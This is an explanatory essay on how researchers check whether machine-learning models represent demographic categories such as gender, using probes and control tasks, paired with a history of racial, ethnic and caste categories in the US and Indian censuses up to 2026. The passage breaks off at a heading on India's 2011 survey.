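# Checking whether trained models still represent the categories their overseers care about

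## What it means for a model to represent a category, and how this is tested

A category is a distinction between groups of people, such as men and women, children and adults, or Black and white, that someone may want to record or respect. Governments write categories into censuses and official forms. A machine-learning model, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data, can form categories that nobody wrote into it, and it can also fail to form ones that people depend on. Researchers check which categories a model has formed by examining both its answers and the numbers it computes to reach them.

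An employer that screens applications with a language model, a model trained to predict text, might remove names so that the model can't tell men from women. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can still do so in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that people associate with a particular gender and ethnic group, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. The models inferred gender with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The added lines were deliberate stereotypes, so ordinary résumés probably give weaker cues. Still, leaving out names did not hide the applicants' gender, because a hobby can serve as a proxy, a feature that lets someone guess which group a person belongs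 to.

Whether the model should make the distinction depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer is the developer, auditor, regulator or official responsible for how a system treats people. An employer who wants blind selection has a reason to keep gender out of the decision, but an auditor who wants to know whether women reach the shortlist as often as men needs gender to compute the two rates. Officials likewise need categories to count a group, compare its wages or health with those of others, direct money to it, or enforce a law against discrimination.

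A government office can lose a category on the form, in the coding of answers or in the published table. If the form has no question about the group, or no box for it, the office never collects the information and would have to ask the public again. In coding, clerks or software assign written answers to a fixed list of codes. Answers that share a code become one group in the data file, and separating them again requires the original answers. A published table may combine several coded groups in a row called "other" while the office's records still keep them separate, in which case statisticians only need to print a new table. Models have loose counterparts to all three: training labels that omit the group, internal numbers that merge two groups, and outputs that do not show a distinction the model has made.

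### Layers, activations and representations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and computes new lists by fixed arithmetic. The numbers a layer computes for an input are called its activations. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta, each layer produces 5,120 activations for every token. The model uses the final layer's activations to produce its next token.

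A representation is the pattern of activations that stands for an input or a concept. The 5,120 numbers define a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. If women's résumés land mostly on one side of a flat boundary and men's on the other, simple arithmetic on the activations separates the groups. Some models output a list of activations for other programs to reuse, which engineers call an embedding.

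Layers cannot add information about the input. Anything the activations reveal about an applicant's gender was already in the résumé, so saying that the activations contain this information is a weak claim. Layers change how easy the information is to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs by the object they show. A simple classifier given only the input pixels was wrong 99% of the time, while one given the activations near the end of the network was wrong 31% of the time.

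### Three questions and four tests

A model can represent a category in several senses. Someone may be able to read the category from the model's activations. The groups may be arranged inside the model as they are in the world, so that groups with similar opinions, for example, lie close together. The model's behaviour may also depend on the category. A model can represent a category in one of these senses but not another. A hiring model might separate men from women almost perfectly in its activations and still give both the same scores. It might also keep four ethnic groups apart but place two of them side by side even though they have little in common outside the model.

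The usual test of whether a category can be read from a model's activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from a weighted sum of those activations.

Concept erasure tests whether a category affects a model's behaviour. Researchers edit the activations so that a given kind of classifier can no longer predict the category from them, then compare the model's answers before and after. If no linear probe beats a constant guess, the edited activations have linear guardedness. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that unchanged answers do not prove the model made no use of the category, since it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. Changed answers can also mislead if the edit removed something else along with the category.

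Activation patching also tests behaviour, but it copies activations instead of deleting them. A researcher has the model score a woman's résumé and saves the activations at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on a man's résumé that is otherwise identical, replacing the activations at the same layer and token with the saved ones. If the score moves towards the woman's, the copied activations carried information the model uses in scoring. The result holds only for the layer and token tested.

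Representational similarity analysis examines how a model arranges groups relative to one another. It compares the distances between groups inside the model with the distances between the same groups in outside data, such as survey answers. Because it trains no classifier, most of the doubts about probes discussed below do not apply to it.

### How a probe is trained and checked

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a probe for gender that shows the whole procedure. They needed conversations with a known user and had none, so they instructed two language models to write 2,400 of them, each with a user assigned the label male or female. GPT-4, a stronger model, read the results and agreed with the assigned label in 93% of cases. To the end of each conversation the researchers added the words "I think the gender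 of this user is", ran LLaMa2Chat-13B on the text, and saved the activations at the last token. For each layer they then trained probes of the form

p = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of 5,120 activations, w is a list of 5,120 weights, w · h is their weighted sum, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w to reduce the errors on labelled examples. The language model itself stays as it was.

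They trained on 80% of the conversations and kept the other 480 for testing. A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, so its accuracy on the training set is uninformative. On the 480 test conversations, the probe on the best layer was 94% accurate.

When researchers try many locations and report the best score on the test data, that score includes some luck. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, probed language models for the quality of school essays and picked the best of as many as 1,024 locations on the test set. They warn that their lead over earlier systems therefore does not show their method to be better. Choosing the location on a separate set avoids this problem. For Chen and colleagues the inflation is probably small, since chance moves an accuracy of 94% on 480 cases by only about one percentage point. Chi and colleagues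 were stricter about what they held out. They tested each probe on an essay topic absent from its training data, so the probe could not succeed by learning how good essays on one topic look.

Even a properly measured accuracy of 94% doesn't show what the probe detects. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that the users in Chen and colleagues' conversations reveal their gender mostly through stereotypes, because a language model invented them. A probe trained on such text may detect only stereotyped topics. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions in which the user either stated a group or stated none, and accuracy reached 100% by the middle layers of all three models. They then applied the probes to conversations in which a user introduced himself as a man and went on to talk about, for example, clothing design.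 In all three models, stereotyped topics could shift the inferred gender away from the stated one. A probe of this kind therefore measures what the model currently infers about a person, which can be wrong.

A confound is a feature that is correlated with a category but isn't part of it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use confounds even when the category's own features would give 100% accuracy. Suppose a probe is trained to detect gender from activations, some of which encode gender and others profession, and the two are correlated in the data. Standard training tends toward the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. If profession correctly separates the examples nearest to a boundary based on gender alone, adding a little weight on profession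 moves those examples further from the boundary. The other examples are far enough away to lose some distance without narrowing the margin. The margin therefore widens, and training settles on a probe that uses profession as well as gender, which can't be detected from its accuracy.

One defence is to measure how well the confounds predict the category by themselves. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probed models for signs that they had seen test questions in training. The paper requires comparing a probe with the strongest classifier that an analyst can build from surface differences between the texts, without the model. Braun's results also show that wording alone can make a probe more accurate in deeper layers. In the baseline runs, accuracy varied between layers by as much as 29.1 points, and it varied most where the texts differed most on the surface. This weakens a common reassurance.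 Chen and colleagues, for example, took their probes' greater accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

Untrained networks give another baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. If a probe does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its accuracy isn't evidence that the network learned the category in training.

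### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the possibility that a probe scores well because it has learned the task itself, not because the model represents the category. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned a random label to each distinct word in the vocabulary and used it every time the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

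If the method were applied to résumés, a probe might predict gender with 95% accuracy. The researcher then tosses a coin once for each first name and labels every résumé under that name with the result, so all the Marias may be heads and all the Annas tails. A second probe of the same design learns these labels and scores 90% on new résumés with familiar names. Selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 points. Guessing would score about 50%, so the second probe has memorised most of the arbitrary labels, and the first could have memorised the gender of each name in the same way. The model may still represent gender, but the 95% is poor evidence for it. If the second probe had scored 55%, selectivity would be 40 points and the 95% would be much stronger evidence.

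Hewitt and Liang found that the choice of probe mattered a great deal:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was a tenth of a point more accurate but lost most of its selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are harder to identify in the second layer and the probe has to rely on something more general.

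Later researchers kept the idea but disputed its details. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, the score on random labels would not depend on the network being probed. But a probe with hidden layers scored 69.6% on random labels when applied to GPT-2, another language model, and 45.7% when applied to a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations too, and low selectivity may mean that words are easy to identify in them, rather than that the probe is too powerful. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed instead measuring effort by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random labels need many more bits than a category that is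 easy to extract.

Control tasks were made for single words, but gender or race belongs to a person or a whole document. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, found it unclear how to extend them. Work from 2026 suggests randomising over whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) concerns probes that predict which steps of a model's written reasoning would rescue a failed answer if someone copied their activations across. Early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes outperformed the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, measured in AUROC, the chance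 that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Memorised labels are useless when the test data contain none of the training words, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks then have no purpose. That argument holds for memorised words but not for a confound such as profession, which carries over to applicants with new names.

Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their reporting standards for probes, followed by using the simplest adequate probe and separately testing whether the model uses the information the probe finds. They accept probes as a way to audit a model for sensitive information, but they don't conclude from a low score that a category is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

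The separate test of use is necessary because experiments show that what a probe reads can differ from what drives the model's behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal components of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, produced the score of a probe for toxic language. Removing the components that served only the probe cut its score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the model's next word. Removing those that served only the next word changed it every time and left the score at about 102. The separation was less clear for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's components changed the next word in a quarter of cases. Chen and colleagues pushed LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations along the direction their gender probe had found and asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The answers changed as intended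 for 80% of the questions. A second probe, trained at a different token, was slightly less accurate at reading gender (91%) but changed the answers as intended for 93% of the questions. So the model's answers did depend on something close to what the probes found, but the more accurate probe matched it less closely.

All of this requires someone to name the category first. Chen and colleagues initially included non-binary as a third gender label but dropped it after finding that the generated conversations conflated it with sexual orientation, so their dashboard had no entry for it. Tan and colleagues took the label "Indian" from Singapore's census and gave those applicants Tamil as their language. A probe trained on that label could not show whether a model distinguishes Tamil speakers from Punjabi speakers, even if the model does so sharply.

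## Race and ethnicity in the United States census, 1930 to 2026

The United States has asked about race in every census since the first, in 1790. Congress has final authority over the count, and the Census Bureau designs and conducts it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the racial and ethnic categories that federal agencies use. Groups have also lobbied to add categories to the form or remove them, and Mexican Americans have done both.

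### "Mexican" as a race in 1930

In 1930, census-takers still decided each person's race. The Bureau told them to record anyone born in Mexico, or with parents born there, as "Mexican" unless the person was definitely white, Black, American Indian, Chinese or Japanese. They counted about 1.4 million people this way, most of whom earlier censuses would have counted as white.

The Mexican government objected, and so did the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), which Mexican Americans in Texas had founded in 1929. They feared the legal consequences, because federal law let only white people and people of African descent become naturalized citizens, and local officials in Texas and elsewhere segregated people they didn't regard as white. In 1935 a federal judge in Buffalo refused citizenship to Timoteo Andrade, a Mexican immigrant, because of his Indian ancestry, and reversed the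 decision only after diplomats intervened. The next year health officials in El Paso began to register Mexican births and deaths as "colored". This lowered the city's white infant death rate by excluding poor Mexican families, whose rate was high, but it didn't prevent any deaths. The officials abandoned the change after LULAC and the Mexican consul protested.

For the 1940 census, the Bureau told census-takers to record Mexicans as white unless they were definitely of Indian or another nonwhite race. It also restated its 1930 totals with Mexicans counted as white, so that the two censuses would be comparable.

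Mexican Americans no longer carried a dangerous label, but nobody could compare their wages or schooling with those of other white people. As a proxy, the Bureau counted white people with Spanish surnames in five southwestern states in 1950 and 1960. That method missed Mexican American women who had taken a husband's non-Spanish surname, and all Mexican Americans living in other states, such as those in Chicago.

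### Spanish origin and Directive 15

By the late 1960s Mexican American organizations wanted a national count. Congress had outlawed discrimination in employment in 1964 and in voting in 1965, and a group that could show how few of its members held jobs or elected office had a better chance of getting those laws enforced. In 1969 the Nixon White House ordered the Bureau to add a question on Spanish origin to the 1970 census. Printers had already started on the main long form, so the Bureau put the question on a different form, which went to only 5% of households. One of the answers was "Central or South American", and many people ticked it because they lived in the central or southern United States.

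Activists rejected the resulting total of about nine million as too low. In 1976 Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to collect and publish statistics on Americans of Spanish origin. In 1980 the Bureau asked every household the question and counted 14.6 million people of Spanish origin.

OMB issued Directive 15 in 1977 so that agencies could compare their records. The directive set four racial categories: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and white. It treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, separate from race, so a Hispanic person could belong to any of the four. Mexican Americans thus got their count without being classified as a race again. OMB said the categories had no scientific or anthropological basis. Agencies needed them mainly to enforce civil rights law.

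The category "Asian or Pacific Islander" grouped Native Hawaiians and Samoans with Americans of Chinese, Indian and Japanese descent. The census form had separate boxes for several of these groups, but a college or health agency that recorded only the four required races could not tell them apart. Native Hawaiians complained that the much larger Asian population hid their disadvantages. In 1997 OMB overruled its advisory committee and split the category into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander". It also allowed people to choose more than one race.

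The 2000 census showed how much the merged category could hide. Among Asians 12.6% lived in poverty, and among Pacific Islanders 17.7%. But there were about 10.2 million Asians and only 0.4 million Pacific Islanders, so a merged rate would have been

(10.2 × 12.6 + 0.4 × 17.7) ÷ 10.6 ≈ 12.8%,

which is close to the national rate of 12.4%. The gap in education was wider. About 44% of Asian adults held a bachelor's degree, against 14% of Pacific Islanders, and the merged figure would have been about 43%. An official reading it would have had no reason to suspect that Pacific Islanders lagged far behind the country as a whole, where 24% held a degree.

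### A box for Middle Eastern or North African origin

Directive 15 defined white people as those with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. An Egyptian immigrant therefore counted as white even if she wrote "Egyptian" on the form. In its 2015 National Content Test, the Bureau sent different versions of the form to about 1.2 million households, assigning them at random so that it could attribute differences in the answers to the forms. The versions varied in whether they combined the questions on Hispanic origin and race, and in whether they offered a box for "Middle Eastern or North African". The Bureau also reinterviewed a sample of respondents in more detail to learn which version had best recorded how they saw themselves.

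Without a box for Middle Eastern or North African origin, most people of that origin answered "White", and a smaller number chose "Some other race". When the box was offered, most of them used it, and the share answering "White" fell steeply. The Bureau concluded in 2017 that the box produced more accurate data. *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived, nor perceive themselves, to be White* (Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores, 2022) reports a later experiment that supports this conclusion. Many people of this origin chose the label when it was offered, and other Americans also tended to see Middle Eastern names and ancestries as not white.

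OMB nevertheless left the standard unchanged under the first Trump administration, and the 2020 form had no such box. People could write an origin on a line under "White", where the examples included "Lebanese" and "Egyptian". The Bureau gave these answers their own codes and reported in 2023 that 3.5 million people had described themselves as Middle Eastern or North African. It still counted most of them as white in its standard race tables, although the data file preserved the category.

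### The 2024 standard

In 2024 the Biden administration revised Directive 15 for the first time since 1997. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), an NPR report, describes the main changes. Forms would ask a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with boxes for "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" alongside the older racial categories. Agencies would no longer have to classify people of Middle Eastern origin as white.

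The main reason for combining the race and ethnicity questions was how Latinos answered the old race question. In 2020 about 42% of Hispanic respondents chose only "Some other race", presumably because none of the listed races described them. An agency that wants to know whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently can do little with that answer.

The combined question creates a different problem because it can leave Afro-Latinos out of the count of Black Americans. On the old form, a Dominican woman who considers herself Black answered one question about Hispanic origin and another about race. On the combined form, she can tick "Hispanic or Latino" and stop, and she is then not counted as Black. Some researchers objected for this reason, and the Census Bureau (2024) listed accurate data on Afro-Latinos among the subjects that need more research.

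Conservatives had a different objection. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy programme for a future Republican president, called for a thorough review because the new data might favour "progressive political agendas". On 5 December 2025, a Trump administration official announced that such a review was under way (Michigan Public, 2025). OMB moved the date by which agencies must change their forms to 28 September 2029. It also twice extended the deadline for agencies' plans for making the change, which had last been due in March 2026, as Michigan Public reported that September.

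In May 2026 the Bureau stopped work on adding the new question to the American Community Survey, its largest survey, citing the second postponement. Meeta Anand of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, warned in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* that the 2030 census might not use the new standard either. The Bureau's rehearsal for the 2030 census, which ended in August in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina, used the 2020 race and ethnicity questions. OMB has not repealed the 2024 standard, and some agencies have already adopted it.

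### Did the category "Hispanic" change the people it describes?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Making Up People* (1986) that some kinds of people come into being together with the categories for them. He later described a loop in which officials or experts classify people, the people learn of the classification and change how they see themselves or act, and the classification no longer fits and has to change. If "Hispanic" is such a case, the label should have changed how people thought of themselves, and their reactions should then have changed the label.

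The sociologist G. Cristina Mora, in *Making Hispanics* (2014), gives the best evidence for the first part. In the 1960s Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Miami had separate organizations and often little interest in one another. Mora shows how census officials, activists and Spanish-language broadcasters built a common category in the 1970s. It let activists claim to speak for a national minority and let broadcasters sell advertisers a national audience. Both groups urged people to identify as Hispanic on the 1980 census, then used the figures to attract members and money.

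But the label did not replace older identities. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Hispanic adults said they most often described themselves by their family's country of origin, and only 24% preferred "Hispanic" or "Latino". Pew also found in 2017 that about half of adults whose Hispanic ancestors had immigrated four or more generations earlier did not identify as Hispanic, despite three decades of official forms that used the category. Among those who did adopt the label, immigration, shared language and discrimination also encouraged them to do so. The effect of the census question can't be separated from these influences because no comparable population lived without it.

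The second part of the loop has firmer support. OMB designed the two questions assuming that Hispanics would pick a race from its list. Millions refused, and their answers led to the combined question of 2024. Protests in the 1930s against the category "Mexican" also changed the census, although the protesters were defending a legal status they already claimed and had not taken on a new identity.

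Changes in the form can also look like changes in people. The number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of that rise to improvements in its questions, coding and processing. Similarly, some people in the National Content Test received a form with a Middle Eastern box, and ticking it did not mean that their identity had changed. Supporting Hacking's claim requires evidence that people's self-understanding changed over years, which census totals alone cannot provide.

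### The 2026 proposal to stop asking

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would ban questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census questionnaire. A separate part of the rule would exclude noncitizens without a green card from the totals used to apportion seats in Congress among the states. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) treats the two parts as independent, so the Bureau could adopt one without the other.

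The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. The public sent 149,928 comments by the 2 November deadline, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that 153 House Democrats wrote to oppose the rule and 45 House Republicans wrote to support it. An outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found 86% opposed to the proposal as a whole. People with strong feelings write such comments, often at the request of a campaign, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion. Americans were more closely divided in a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Counting Race*, conducted when the Bureau still planned to use the combined question in 2030. In that survey, 46% said federal surveys should ask about race and a third said they should not.

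The Bureau must send Congress the topics of the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Opponents are likely to sue. A new president could also withdraw the rule after taking office in January 2029, though by then the Bureau would have little time to test a different form.

### Assigning race from government records

The ban would apply only to the census form, so the government could still record race by other means. Contreras reports that the Bureau could take demographic data from existing records and keep asking about race in the American Community Survey. The Bureau already assigns race and ethnicity to people in some of its work with such records.

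The Bureau replaces the name and Social Security number in each file with a code, so staff can link a person's records without seeing who the person is. It can then look up the race the person gave in an earlier census or survey, or on an application for a federal programme. If the sources disagree, the Bureau applies a rule, such as using the most recent answer the person gave directly. If no source has an answer, software can copy a relative's or neighbour's.

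The method works worst for people who are new to the files. A child born after 2020 has never answered a census, and since the late 1980s most parents have obtained their baby's Social Security number through a hospital process that does not record race. Recent immigrants have few records of any kind. Old answers also go out of date. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler et al., 2017) linked the answers of 162 million people in the 2000 and 2010 censuses and found that about 6% had changed their answer on race or Hispanic origin. A file that lists someone only as white cannot show whether the person would have ticked "Middle Eastern or North African".

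Civil rights groups also object on principle. Until 1960 census-takers usually decided a person's race, and since then people have mostly answered for themselves. Assigning race from records would return part of that decision to the government. The proposal does not settle whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030, and the Bureau has not explained how it would otherwise produce detailed counts by race.

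Analysts without access to linked records can still guess race from a name and an address, but the guess itself depends on the census. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two census tables:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first term is the share of people with the surname who belong to each race, and the second is the share of each race that lives in the area. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's area is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67%. Researchers and regulators have used such estimates to look for discrimination by lenders, who usually aren't allowed to ask borrowers their race. If the census stopped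 collecting race, both tables would need another source or become increasingly out of date.

### The case for a colour-blind count

The administration's main argument is about the purpose of the census. The Constitution requires a census in order to apportion seats, and a state's number of seats depends on how many people live there, whatever their race. In its notice, the Bureau says the process "should be colorblind" and describes race as an immaterial personal characteristic. This is correct for apportionment, but it shows only that the government may run a census without race, not that it should. The census has had other uses for most of its history, and the law allows the Bureau to collect further information along with the count. The figures also guide about $2.8 trillion of federal spending a year, according to Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity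 data wouldn’t be gathered*.

A shorter form might also persuade more people to reply. Dillman, Sinclair and Clark (1993) mailed different census forms to households at random and found that shorter ones brought more replies. In the same experiment, asking for Social Security numbers lowered the response, which counts against another part of the proposal, under which the Bureau might ask about citizenship or legal status. The Bureau's own research suggests that a citizenship question would make the count less accurate. Removing two familiar questions and adding a threatening one could easily lower the response overall.

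The privacy argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. The Bureau once attacked its own published 2010 tables by reconstructing individual records from them and matching these to commercial files of names and addresses. It correctly identified about 52 million people. The commercial files already contained age and sex, so an attacker would mainly have learned race and ethnicity. If the census didn't ask about those, such an attack would reveal much less.

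The administration's own actions have weakened this argument. For the 2020 census, the Bureau protected people's privacy by adding small random errors to its tables, a method called noise infusion. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, restricted that method, so the Bureau must use an older technique or withhold figures. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) warns that the restrictions could reduce the published data on race even if the Bureau keeps asking about it, since small groups in small places are the easiest to identify.

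### Civil rights, redistricting and health

Opponents of the proposal point first to voting. Roll Call (2026) notes that lawyers often use census data to prove racial discrimination in how states draw electoral districts. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, minority voters who challenged a map had to show that they were numerous and compact enough to form a majority in some district, that they voted together, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat their candidates. To show the first, they needed counts by race for areas as small as a city block. To show the other two, experts compared each precinct's racial make-up with its votes, because ballots are secret. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights legal organization, told the Bureau that it needs reliable census data to investigate complaints, bring suits and win them.

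This argument has lost some force. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court limited the Voting Rights Act and struck down Louisiana's congressional map, according to headlines collected in The Census Project's *2026 Media* (2026). If fewer suits under the Act can succeed, lawyers will have less use for the data. But when a voter accuses a legislature of sorting people by race and the legislature denies it, both sides still have to show where people of each race live.

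The administration says there is a "reduced need" for the question, partly because other sources exist. The most important of these, the American Community Survey, is too small for this work. Over five years it reaches roughly one household in thirteen, or about 100 people in a neighbourhood of 1,300. If 20% of the residents are Black, the estimate could easily be off by eight points either way. The true margin is wider because members of a household usually share a race, so 100 people in 40 households provide less information than 100 people from separate households. The survey also depends on the census, because statisticians weight its answers to match official population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, and those estimates start from the last census. If the 2030 count had no race data, they would have to build that baseline from the linked records.

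Public health researchers face a similar difficulty, because they compare a disease's death rates across groups by dividing the deaths recorded on death certificates by the population counted in the census. Anand, of the Leadership Conference, told Wang (2026), in *Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census*, that the data are what "we use to determine health outcomes". Ending the question would not remove any difference in death rates, but would make it harder to measure. Someone who believes that government should never sort citizens by race may accept that. Employers who screen applicants with a language model face the same choice between ignoring a group and taking account of it.

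### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

The history of the census also offers a serious reason not to record groups. The 1940 form listed "Japanese" as a race. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Bureau published tables showing where Japanese Americans lived. In early 1942 it sent the army counts for areas as small as city blocks and lent it a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick. The army used the figures to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government held about 120,000 people in camps, most of them American citizens.

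The law forbade the Bureau to disclose individual answers, and the block counts contained none. Congress then suspended that protection for the rest of the war. The demographer William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported in 2007 that the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943. Kenneth Prewitt, then the Bureau's director, had apologized in 2000 for its part in the removal.

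It is hard to say how much the census contributed. The army could also have found people through registers of foreign residents, business directories and neighbours, and it would probably have attempted the removal without the tables. But planners used the tables to see how many people to expect and where, which made the operation faster and more thorough. Confidentiality rules that protect only individuals do not prevent this, because an army can decide where to send soldiers using only the total for each block.

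Leaving a group off the list of races does not reliably protect it. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave customs officials tables counting people with Arab ancestry, one of them broken down by postal code. The race question had no box for Arab Americans, who were officially counted as white. The Bureau took the figures from a separate ancestry question in the 2000 census and had already published the data.

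The historian Anderson knows this history better than almost anyone and still opposes the 2026 proposal. *The 2030 Census is in Trouble* (Anderson, 2026) compares the planned changes to taking a sledgehammer to part of the American state. This opposition is consistent with the history, because the proposal would remove much less of the danger than it seems to. If the Bureau assigns race from linked files, it will still hold a race for most residents and a way to find their addresses. A government that wanted to locate a minority would have much the same information as before, and residents could no longer correct the entry or leave it blank.

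## Caste in the Indian census, dropped after 1931 and asked again for 2027

On 14 August 2026, a month before the American proposal to stop asking about race, the Indian government published the questions for its next census, including one that asks everyone for their caste. The 1931 census was the last in India to publish a full national count of castes.

Castes are groups that people are born into. Most Indians marry within their caste. Castes have a traditional ranking, and many have a traditional occupation. The government also sorts communities into broader classes, which determine who can claim reserved places in public jobs, universities and elected bodies. Scheduled Castes are those that other Hindus once treated as untouchable. Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities, many of them in hills and forests. Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are other groups that the government considers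 socially and educationally disadvantaged. OBC is an administrative class, not the name of a caste, as Sharma explains in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* (2026). India has no single list of all its castes. The central government and the states keep separate OBC lists, so a family may qualify for a reserved state job but not for a central one.

### Why India stopped counting

British officials recorded caste in the censuses from 1872 to 1931. People answered in their own words, and census offices sorted the answers with indexes of caste names. C. Chandramouli, who ran the 2011 census, argues in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026) that these counts turned fluid identities into rigid ones and encouraged castes to compete for status. For example, after the 1901 census ranked castes by social standing, caste associations petitioned officials for a higher rank.

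The 1941 census also asked about caste, but the wartime government saved money by not compiling national tables. From 1951 independent India published counts only for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which it needed because the constitution reserves seats in parliament for both in proportion to their numbers. India's leaders wanted a common citizenship to replace caste. They worried more that the tables would keep caste alive than that a government would use them to find a minority, as the American army did with census tables in 1942.

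Caste names still appeared on the 1951 slips, and clerks in the Punjab region copied them into a glossary without trying to standardize them. The preface to the Census of India (1956) noted that many of the names were synonyms and that others referred to sub-castes or clans, so officials knew by 1956 about the problem that later spoiled the 2011 count.

### Estimating the backward classes from 1931

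The constitution also allows special help for backward classes, and someone had to work out who and how many they were. Two national commissions, which reported in 1955 and 1980, both relied on the 1931 census. The second, under the politician B. P. Mandal, arrived at its total by subtraction. It took the whole population as 100%, then removed Scheduled Castes and Tribes, non-Hindus, and the Hindu castes it regarded as advanced:

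100 − 22.56 − 16.16 − 17.58 = 43.70%

The Mandal Commission counted everyone left over as backward Hindus. It then assumed that backward groups were about as common among non-Hindus, which added 8.40 percentage points and brought the total to 52% of the population.

The figures for religion and for Scheduled Castes and Tribes were recent, but the 17.58% for advanced castes came from 1931. If those castes grew more slowly than the rest of the population over the next fifty years, the estimate for OBCs was too low. If the commission overlooked some advanced castes, the estimate was too high, because any caste it missed was counted as backward. A national sample survey in 2004–05, which asked households whether they were OBC, put the share at about 41%, a difference of more than 100 million people from the commission's estimate.

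The error had little effect on the OBC quota for central government jobs. Court rulings kept reserved places below half of the total, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes already had 22.5%, so the 27% Mandal recommended for OBCs was the most available under either estimate. Accurate numbers matter more for dividing that 27%. An official commission under the judge G. Rohini found in 2018 that about a quarter of the listed OBC communities had received 97% of the jobs and university places. To judge whether the rest are losing out, officials need to know how many people belong to each caste, which neither the 1980 estimate nor the sample survey can provide.

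### The 2011 survey

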